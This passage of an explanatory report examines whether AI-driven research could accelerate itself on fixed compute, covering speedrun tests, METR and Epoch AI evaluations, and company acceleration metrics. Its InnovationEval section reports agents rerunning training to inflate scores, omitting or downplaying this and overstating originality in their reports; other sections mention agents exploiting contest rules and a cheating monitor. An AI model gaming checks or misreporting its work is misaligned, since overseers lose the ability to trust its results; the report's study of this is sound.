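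This reasoning assumes that data problems lengthen every doubling of efficiency by the same factor. If r is 1.2 and λ is 1, each doubling takes about 89% as long as the one before. The acceleration would disappear if the factor grew by about 12% with each doubling. That could happen if more advanced training tasks took much longer to build and check. Algorithms that learned from fewer examples would reduce the factor. Davidson's argument shows that data problems need not stop an explosion, but showing that they would not stop one would require knowing how the factor changes as AI improves.

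A reader commenting on the article in Forethought's newsletter suggested that good research judgement in a fast-changing field may require learning from few examples, so progress might not accelerate until AI can do this about as well as people. Davidson expects AI to match human researchers before then, because its speed, knowledge and numbers would make up for this weakness. Humans would probably still do the parts of research with the least data, which would help a company with a fixed staff but not one that relied on AI alone.

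### When answers are hard to check

In mathematics and programming, a model can generate many problems and keep only the answers that pass an automatic check. No program can immediately check whether a research project is worth starting, but a company can often get the missing data by running experiments to see which ideas improve its models. If it can run 100 large experiments a month, its AI gets only 1,200 results a year to learn from. Getting enough data would then take more compute, unless AI learns to get much more from each result.

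People also do much of the work of designing good training tasks. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds them for leading AI developers, told Transformer that the supply of experts is a serious limit. His company needs specialists in attacking AI systems and can hire only so many. He said trying to expand too quickly just produces "slop".

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, gave an AI agent 11,000 hours of chip time to improve the training data for a small model that answers questions about images. The model design, training code and compute budget were fixed. The agent raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 58.8% to 62.8%, beating a data mixture that five researchers had spent months developing. Its best run used no newly generated data. It repeated scarce data, put longer answers before shorter ones and dropped the third of each source's images that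 matched their text least well. This is only a partial test of progress on fixed data, because the agent could import outside datasets and chose its changes using the same benchmarks that measured its success, and such automatic checks can be wrong.

For three days, a grading program misled the agent by marking some correct answers wrong because of a line break after the answer letter. The agent changed the training data to fix a weakness the model didn't have. On a science test, one run appeared to score 64.6%, against 69.2% for the original mixture. After the agent found the fault, the corrected scores were 77.6% and 76.0%, so the run had done better. The agent could find the fault because it could read the grading code and see the right answers. When nobody knows the right answer, such an error could go unnoticed and shape the next generation of models.

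### From the laboratory to the outside world

Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, thinks this problem would be severe outside AI research. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he argues that an isolated AI would get better at its own tests without improving as much at the real tasks. He notes that, on one benchmark, the people who maintain the software would reject nearly half of the programming solutions that automatic graders accept.

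Reed argues that learning from fewer examples won't help if there are no examples at all. The internet contains plenty of advice about negotiating or running a company, but few records of every step someone took and whether it worked. Some of this information doesn't exist until people respond to a real product or offer, so a simulation can't supply it.

Davidson replies that a learning algorithm can transfer to new subjects even when a trained model can't. A model that has learned chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. Researchers could develop an algorithm on some computer tasks, test it on very different ones and then try it on a few real jobs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Davidson guesses that AI could learn to automate most work in competitive industries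 within a year of an explosion. He defended his view on data again in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode from November.

Reed doubts that researchers could choose the best learning algorithm without a wide range of real problems to test it on. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, collecting enough recordings would take months and the first attempt to learn from them would fail. Repeated delays like this could add several years.

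Most of this dispute is about how soon AI would master work outside AI research, and the feedback loop doesn't require that. But Reed also thinks AI research depends on unwritten knowledge, such as how to choose projects and run huge computing clusters. If a company froze its data before its AI learned these skills, it would still need human researchers, and the explosion might not begin.

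## What AI researchers have achieved in tests with fixed budgets

AI systems can already run small research projects on their own, so researchers can test how much progress these systems make with a fixed number of chips and no outside help. They do well when a task comes with a score to improve, mostly by combining and tuning methods that people have already published. They have done much worse when they needed a new idea.

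### A speedrun with the model and data frozen

In August 2026, Prime Intellect, which trains models and builds tools for automated research, ran the test that comes closest to fixed compute and data. The company's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model efficiently. This version fixes the small model's design and training data. The agents had to reach a target loss in as few training steps as possible, and could change only the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model after each batch of data), the learning-rate schedule, the model's starting values and a few related settings.

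Each agent had eight chips and no internet access. It started from a script that needed 3,290 steps to reach the target loss, while the best human entry needed 2,600. The agent knew that a better method existed, but not what it was. To claim an improvement, it had to train the model eight times with fixed random seeds, and the average loss had to beat the target by a margin that would occur by chance only about once in a thousand attempts. Prime Intellect set these rules because agents in its earlier tests had exploited looser ones. An AI monitor that checked the runs every hour found no cheating in hundreds of reports.

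Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, cutting the number of steps to 2,726 in 8.7 days, which closed 82% of the gap to the human record. Claude Opus 5 came second with 54%, followed by the open-weight model Kimi K3 with 52%.

The whole gap was fairly small, however. People had removed 21% of the steps and Fable 5 removed 17%. If each step takes the same compute, Fable 5's gain is about a quarter of a doubling in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a doubling adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a gain of this size in a leading training run would add a little over one point. The real gain may be smaller, because the contest measures only the number of steps, and an optimizer that does more arithmetic per step can win without saving compute. Prime Intellect is also not strongly convinced that speedrun methods work in larger runs.

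### Old ideas, better experiments

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost every model found the same helpful changes, such as limiting how far each update could move the weights and keeping the learning rate high for longer. These changes all resemble published techniques.

The stronger models gained more from these ideas because they ran better experiments. They repeated trials with borderline results, removed components that had stopped helping and retried ideas that had failed in an earlier version of the script. When Fable 5 could find no more gains from single changes, it began testing pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together. One late retest saved 31 steps. Weaker models often dropped an idea after a single bad trial. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of bugs in its own code.

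After a day on the same number of chips, Fable 5 had saved 280 steps and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only 56. The ranking hardly changed when Prime Intellect compared the models after equal numbers of experiments instead of equal time. This is some evidence that better judgement can make up for limited compute. But these agents were looking for improvements that people had already shown to exist, and judgement may add less when nobody knows whether any improvements remain.

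An earlier experiment tested originality more directly. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked on the same contest for two weeks in the spring. They did about 10,000 training runs, using roughly 14,000 chip-hours, and could read human contestants' submissions. Opus set a record of 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry at the time. In one phase, the rules required every idea to be new. Both agents proposed many, but neither could improve on the baseline.

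Fable 5's later result beat that spring record by about 200 steps without access to other people's entries, so the models are getting better at this work. Prime Intellect still can't tell whether the lack of new ideas comes from the speedrun or from a limit in the models. Invention is possible in the speedrun, since people invented Muon, the optimizer that most entries now start from, for an earlier version of it. Developers have since used Muon to train large models such as Kimi K2. Inventing something may have been easier in that earlier version, when fewer people had worked on the problem.

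### How the gains tailed off

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a table of results from the August experiment, gives each model's step count after 24 hours and at the end of its best run. These figures show how quickly progress slowed.

| Model | Length of run | Gap closed after one day | Gap closed by the end | Steps saved on the first day | Steps saved per day afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
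| Claude Fable 5 | 8.7 days | 41% | 82% | 280 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 days | 36% | 54% | 245 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.6 days | 24% | 52% | 165 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.0 days | 16% | 39% | 110 | 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 days | 19% | 36% | 130 | 23 |

Fable 5 saved about as many steps on its first day as in the 7.7 days that followed. The later rates aren't directly comparable between models, because a longer run includes more of the slow period.

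Prime Intellect chose the runs in a way that slightly exaggerates the slowdown. It usually started at least three runs per model, compared them after about a day and continued only the most promising one, whose early lead was probably partly luck. At that point, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps. Luck on that scale could explain most of the slowdown for Opus 4.8, but very little of it for Fable 5.

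### What the same money buys from people

A slowdown is less of a problem for automated research if people slow down just as much. METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, compared AI with people in July 2026, using the original version of the speedrun, in which the score is training time. It proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. AI achieves more than people on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it.

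To estimate what it costs people to cut training time, METR interviewed two prolific contestants and asked an AI model to judge how many hours of work went into each entry. It concluded that people needed about 16 hours for each 1% cut, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six AI models a training script that ran in about 86 seconds, along with access to 32 chips. Each model could spend up to $10,000 over five days, which had to cover both the AI and its experiments.

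The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their final scripts. GPT-5.5 made the script about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, with expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300 respectively. METR estimates that people with the full $10,000 would have gained about 4%.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If a 1% gain costs people only $1,000, both horizons fall below $200. If it costs $10,000, they rise to $9,400 and $14,400. METR thinks its set-up wasted money, because experiments accounted for about 70–90% of the cost of most runs. Human contestants spent little on compute, and one told METR that they were short of ideas rather than compute. But METR doubts that a cheaper set-up would have made the final gains much larger.

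The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted about 70% of them, but those accounted for only 50–60% of the speed-up. The best change was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by timing each step of training. Most of the others adjusted settings and would help little in training other models. A few exploited the contest, for instance by stopping training as soon as the loss reached the target.

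People's progress did not show a similar slowdown. The human effort behind each 1% gain stayed about the same between the entries that trained in three minutes and those that took a minute and a half. In the growth model, this would put β, the exponent for ideas getting harder to find, close to zero, which would make r very large. METR doubts that the pattern holds over a wider range, and its figures for past effort are rough. One contestant's tools and intuition had improved while the remaining ideas became scarcer, and the two effects may have cancelled out for a while.

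### The apple-picking model

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR use an analogy with apple picking to explain why AI might collect improvements quickly and then stall. AI picks quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. People are slower but can reach more of the tree.

Suppose 20 improvements remain, each worth 1%. AI can find four of them at $200 each, and people can find any of them at $2,500 each. Ignoring compounding, the results are:

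| Budget | Gain from AI alone | Gain from people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 2% | 0.2% |
| $800 | 4% | 0.3% |
| $10,000 | 4% | 4% |
| $50,000 | 4% | 20% |

The expenditure horizon here is $10,000. AI looks more than ten times as productive as people in a small test but only a fifth as productive in a large one, because once it has found its four improvements, running it again or running a thousand copies adds nothing. A company could still save money by taking the first four improvements from AI and the other 16 from people, which would cost $40,800 instead of $50,000.

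The model also predicts that AI's performance relative to people's depends on how much work AI has already done on a problem, but not on how much people have done. This is because AI leaves only the high apples, whereas people pick from high and low branches alike and so leave about the same mix as before.

The spring speedrun fits this account, since both agents made steady progress with known methods but no progress when every idea had to be new. Intology's NanoGPT-Bench fits it too. The benchmark gave agents about 2.7 days on eight chips, according to Prime Intellect, and they recovered less than a tenth of the progress people had made in five months.

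The model also predicts that AI should beat people when budgets are small, as happened in a test in safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents built on Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, such as deception, without making it much less capable. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and tried it in runs of about 30 minutes on a single chip. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The best AI methods beat the people's methods, and starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. The comparison favours AI somewhat, because it uses the agents' best methods and eight hours is a short time for a person to learn a new problem.

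Other results fit the model less well. In METR's test, each doubling of spending added roughly the same gain for the newer AI models, at least into the thousands of dollars. Fable 5 was still finding improvements after a week. These AI models seem to be limited more by steeply diminishing returns than by a point beyond which they can't make progress.

One reason for this pattern may be that original changes take more effort than copied ones, by a factor of about eight per 1% gain in METR's data on human contestants. An AI that knows the published research can quickly work through the ideas worth copying. After that, each gain takes much more effort, even if AI can invent as well as people do.

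A stall would not necessarily prevent a software intelligence explosion. A company could use the improvements AI can find to train a better model, which might then find improvements that the earlier one could not. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that leading models struggled to reproduce known speedrun improvements even with detailed hints. AI can find more improvements now, but human researchers and growing amounts of compute produced much of that advance, so it is weak evidence of how far AI could extend its own abilities on fixed chips.

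### Matching a recent human invention

Speedruns reward small gains on a score that an agent can check within minutes, while Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can produce something closer to a discovery. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first task, in which an agent had to develop a new post-training method as good as one that people had recently published. The published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to learn from its own mistakes.

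Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 chip-hours and a strong existing method to improve on. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or could use the internet. The models had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared results at similar training times and counted only real changes to the method, the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods that the model had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

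Fable 5's result in InnovationEval contrasts sharply with its speedrun result. In the speedrun, it used eight chips for 8.7 days, or at most about 1,700 chip-hours, a little over half of what it had in InnovationEval. The extra compute did not make up for the harder task. One likely reason for the difference is that InnovationEval required a new idea, though the two tasks also differ in the kind of training involved.

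Both models made their work look better in their reports than it was. When they couldn't make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but in its report it mentioned them only in passing and only for some measurements. GPT-5.6 Sol left its own reruns out of its report. Both models also described their methods as more original than they were.

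Because reports can be misleading, a company relying on automated research would have to check each claim, which takes either people's time or more compute. Prime Intellect avoided the problem by requiring eight training runs for every claimed improvement, which is feasible with a very small model. METR ran its agents' claimed improvements more than 40 times. A company could not repeat a large training run that often on a fixed number of chips.

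Epoch AI then tested two newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly recreating SDPO. It searched the starting code for the method's name but never mentioned the method in its report. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several bad results and presented a different change as its main contribution, though that change added little to its score. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these attempts matched the original result. AI therefore has trouble both thinking of a complicated idea and carrying it out.

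This is only one task, and the standard is high because researchers tend to publish ideas that worked. An ordinary human team with 3,000 chip-hours might not match SDPO either. Owen and Bye also report that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

AI's lack of original ideas matters less the further known ideas can take AI research. Patel expects a great deal of progress from patiently combining known ideas, and the speedruns show that AI can already do this on a small scale. But if known ideas run out, tuning would produce only a short burst of growth, and the company would then have to wait for a new invention. InnovationEval tests whether AI can come up with such an invention, and so far AI has been unable to.

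### Research without a score

In both kinds of test, the agents knew what they were supposed to improve, but much research begins without a clear measure of success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from work that had not yet been published. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate how often AI would succeed, but the results suggest that writing the code and running the experiments are no longer the main obstacle.

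METR found a similar weakness when it widened its time-horizon tests in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, one task was to design a new test of AI abilities, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

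The gap seems to be narrowing. On the design task, METR rated the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, because people have to judge the work and may disagree.

It is hard to train AI systems to choose research directions, and to measure how well they choose, because results may take months and may not show whether the choice was good. Automated researchers could therefore become much better at improving a score while still relying on people to choose the score.

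### People working with better models

AI worked alone in all of these tests. People working with AI could do better than either would alone, since people can choose the direction and leave AI to find the improvements it is capable of finding.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study of such teams. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had up to eight hours of active work to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, so the newer model made people about 1.8 times as fast.

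Comparing two models also avoids a problem that undermined METR's attempts to compare work with and without AI. Many developers now refuse to join a study that might require them to work without AI, according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Those who still take part may be the ones who benefit least from AI, which would make it look less useful than it is.

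Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is about 15% more research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By a rough calculation, the pilot's 1.8-fold speed-up would meet that threshold if it applied to all research and Fable 5 scored no more than about four points higher than Opus 4.6 on the index.

The 1.8 figure almost certainly doesn't apply to all research. Making a script run faster is the kind of task AI does best, because anyone can check the result by timing it. The figure also measures savings in people's active time. A team that finished its own work in half the time would still have to wait for its experiments, and on fixed compute that wait could take up most of the project.

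## How much AI is already speeding up research inside AI companies

Controlled tests measure what AI can do on one task, but a company's progress depends on all the work its researchers do. The best evidence about a whole company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave outside evaluators access to some of its internal records. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

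### What METR could see

METR's team, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, worked on the review from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team examined test results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Its access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models was restricted, and the company could refuse its requests.

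Anthropic could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR had the right to disclose that this had happened, and it says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so even the full report might leave room for disagreement.

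### The 1.9-fold estimate

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers tasks whose answers can be checked. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

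The interval understates the uncertainty, because the result also depends on how METR analysed the scores. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

The lower figure has at least two possible explanations. METR notes that Anthropic's scores had grown comparatively slowly before, so some of its acceleration could be catching up with competitors. Other developers might also be getting less help from AI than Anthropic, so including them would hide part of the effect at Anthropic. Separately, Anthropic's scores could have risen faster than its models' ability if it had increasingly tuned them to the kinds of test in the index.

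Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from public models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. Adding recent unreleased models makes that explanation harder to defend and raises the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published for an earlier model.

METR bases its overall judgement on the redacted evidence as well as the index. It puts the pace in October 2026 at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, and says it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

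### How much of it came from AI

A company's progress can speed up without help from AI. Epoch AI had earlier found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently because of the arrival of reasoning models. METR therefore had to ask what else had changed at Anthropic.

It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought other non-AI factors had probably contributed in late 2025, but by October 2026 it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the added speed, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of twice its old pace. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

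The 80% figure is a judgement that outsiders can't reconstruct. METR said it had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the figure, according to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

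### Why this is not a test of fixed compute

METR's finding that compute growth doesn't explain the acceleration means only that training compute did not start growing faster. Compute was still growing, and Anthropic was still hiring. METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year. By Kwa's (2026) calculation, this increases research input about 1.6-fold each year even if researchers get no more done. A company with fixed compute would lose that increase.

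The assessment is therefore good evidence that AI can raise a research organisation's output, which sceptics could still doubt a year earlier. It is much weaker evidence on whether the feedback loop could sustain itself. AI's share of the work was also rising quickly, and a rising share speeds up research even if r is below one. Outsiders would need to know how much research effort each new model added to compare Anthropic with the threshold of about 15% more effort per point of capability, and METR's figures don't show this.

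Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence that a shortage of experiments is not about to stop progress. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and a company that keeps adding chips is less likely to hit a bottleneck.

### Anthropic's automation index

AI companies have also begun to publish their own measures. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their compute. It reported that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

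A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026, and grouped them into the 378 detailed categories mentioned earlier. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's role. The ratings use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) through assistance, collaboration and leadership to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction while people supervise.

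AI was not fully autonomous in any category, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

Claude judges its own contribution, which is a weakness of the index, but people could check its judgments by rating a sample of the tasks themselves. A harder problem is that a fairly small improvement in the model can move many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time, so a jump from 1% to 26% in six months doesn't mean that AI became 26 times as useful.

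The index also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up the work. If the 26% were a share of working time, and AI did all of that work instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. It could go faster if AI also sped up the tasks on which it collaborates. But the remaining work may be the hardest to automate. METR found that AI had yet to carry out any major, high-impact model-training task independently.

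### OpenAI's measures of agent use

OpenAI's figures mostly describe how much AI its researchers use. The most dramatic is a 100-fold rise, reported in July, in the share of research compute going to internal coding. Since no share can exceed 100%, the starting share must have been 1% or less. The rise shows that managers thought coding agents were a better use of those chips than the alternatives, but not how much faster algorithms improved as a result.

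In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for each workday of human labour. Kahn describes this as three days of research output, but OpenAI refers only to effort, which includes time agents spend on failed ideas.

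A few heavy users may also account for much of the activity. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher comes closer to measuring research, and it was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But it also depends on how many chips the company has and how large each experiment is. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

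### From lines of code to research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Much of the code is also unrelated to improving algorithms. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's service by a factor of 1,000. These fixes helped customers but didn't reduce the compute needed to train a model.

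Kwa estimated how much an eightfold increase in code could speed up research. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time on coding and that AI helped with nothing else. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is one, the speed-up is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. He found that other elasticities give almost the same answer. If coding and other work are hard to substitute for each other, researchers will have moved the time they saved on coding to other work, so AI must have made coding far more than eight times as fast to produce this much code.

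Kwa then allowed for differences in the code. AI probably speeds up routine code more than difficult code, and it may use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though the uncertainty was large. The last column of the table applies a formula from Greenblatt, cited by Kwa, that weights labour at 55% and compute at 45% in research.

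| Assumptions, each added to the one before | Speed-up of researchers | Speed-up of research with the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| Coding took half of researchers' time | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| AI speeds up routine code more than difficult code | 2.3 to 2.7 times | 1.6 to 1.7 times |
| AI's code is 1.8 times as long for the same job | 1.8 to 2.1 times | 1.4 to 1.5 times |

Eight times as much code could thus mean research only about one and a half times as fast. The figure could be lower if researchers use AI to write code of little value. Kwa's examples from METR include making a diagram of all the tasks in a project and redoing a project's entire statistics for a single check. The figure could be higher if AI also helps with reading, planning or analysis, which the calculation ignores. His own central estimate for researchers is about 2.5 times.

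### Why self-ratings mislead

Staff surveys cover all of a researcher's work, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. AI has improved greatly since then, and Anthropic's staff have far more practice with it, so the error may now be much smaller, but nobody has shown that such estimates have become reliable.

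Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in a March 2026 poll of 130 people, but Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey, from the company's February 2026 risk report, and concluded in May that the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk. It cited the sample size, the way Anthropic framed the survey and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. By October, some estimates in informal polls on Anthropic's internal messaging system were as high as 12-fold. METR gave those limited weight too, because people had put little thought into their answers.

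Even accurate answers would describe only people's output. Algorithmic progress also depends on how many experiments the company can run and how many easy improvements are left.

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement more directly. It took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. The best model in November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the test can show that models are improving but not that they have better judgement than researchers.

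### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra argues that METR's result implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute, and AI sped up only progress in algorithms. For overall progress to double, algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, a range she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Improving algorithms also takes experiments, which need compute. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, researchers' labour must have increased by the square of that speed-up, or four- to ninefold.

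Cotra then raises this to about tenfold, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days of work for each day that passes outside. She notes that her estimate is close to the twelvefold gain some staff reported, but the polls' flaws make the match weak evidence for it.

Squaring makes the answer very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table repeats the calculation for several of METR's figures, before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find. It assumes that algorithms and training compute had contributed equally to progress, and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

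| Acceleration of overall progress | Acceleration of algorithms | Increase in research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times (lowest of METR's methods) | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times (central estimate) | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times (highest of METR's methods) | 4.8 times | 23 times |

The lower figures are compatible with Kwa's much smaller estimate for the spring, so the public evidence doesn't establish a tenfold speed-up. Cotra's figure is still reasonable if METR's central estimate is right.

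Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. But the acceleration can keep compounding on its own only if r is above one.

A doubling of pace doesn't establish that condition. By her own argument, ideas get harder to find, so AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at the new speed. By Ho and Whitfill's figures, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute about 3.7-fold. If that was just enough to keep algorithms improving at their old pace, and labour and compute are equally important, AI would have to multiply the work done per employee by more than eight every year to keep algorithms improving twice as fast. If compute and staff stopped growing, the yearly factor would have to be more than 70.

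Algorithms that used to become three times as efficient each year would become nine times as efficient at the doubled pace. If AI did all the research and the gains only increased the number of copies, research labour would grow ninefold a year, far short of the 70-fold growth needed. If each doubling of efficiency were worth two doublings of labour, as Greenblatt came to think, labour would grow 81-fold, which could be just enough for the loop to sustain itself. Experiments that used less compute would make this easier. So the extrapolation on fixed compute depends on the same unmeasured quantities as the earlier estimates of r, and METR's assessment doesn't provide them.

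The previous acceleration gives another reason for caution. Epoch AI compared different curves and found that a pair of straight lines best fit the three measures that had sped up. Progress had moved to a faster pace and then held it. The current acceleration has a different cause and may behave differently, but one year of data is hardly enough to tell a one-time speedup from the start of a continuing acceleration.

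### Forecasts from 2025 and events since

Few forecasters expected research to speed up this soon. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, published in August 2025, AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

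Fifteen months later, METR's best estimate for Anthropic was a doubling, and it considered a tripling possible. Both medians now look low, with more than two years to go. This doesn't settle the forecast, because METR's estimate for Anthropic covers one company and tasks with clear answers, and the estimate for all developers is only 1.4 times. Specialists closer to the subject also underestimated the change. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

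Anthropic's assessments also changed quickly. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when the company's progress is twice as fast as the best pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In April, the company said AI's effect was "well short of" a doubling. In August, it said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

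In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its amended share-offering document of November 10, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

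## How much improvement is left to find on existing hardware

Even if r starts well above one, automated research on a fixed set of chips must eventually run out of improvements. No algorithm could make a pocket calculator perform like an expert, and a data centre full of chips also has a limit, though a much higher one. The distance to that limit determines how large a software intelligence explosion could be, although a shortage of experiments might end one much sooner.

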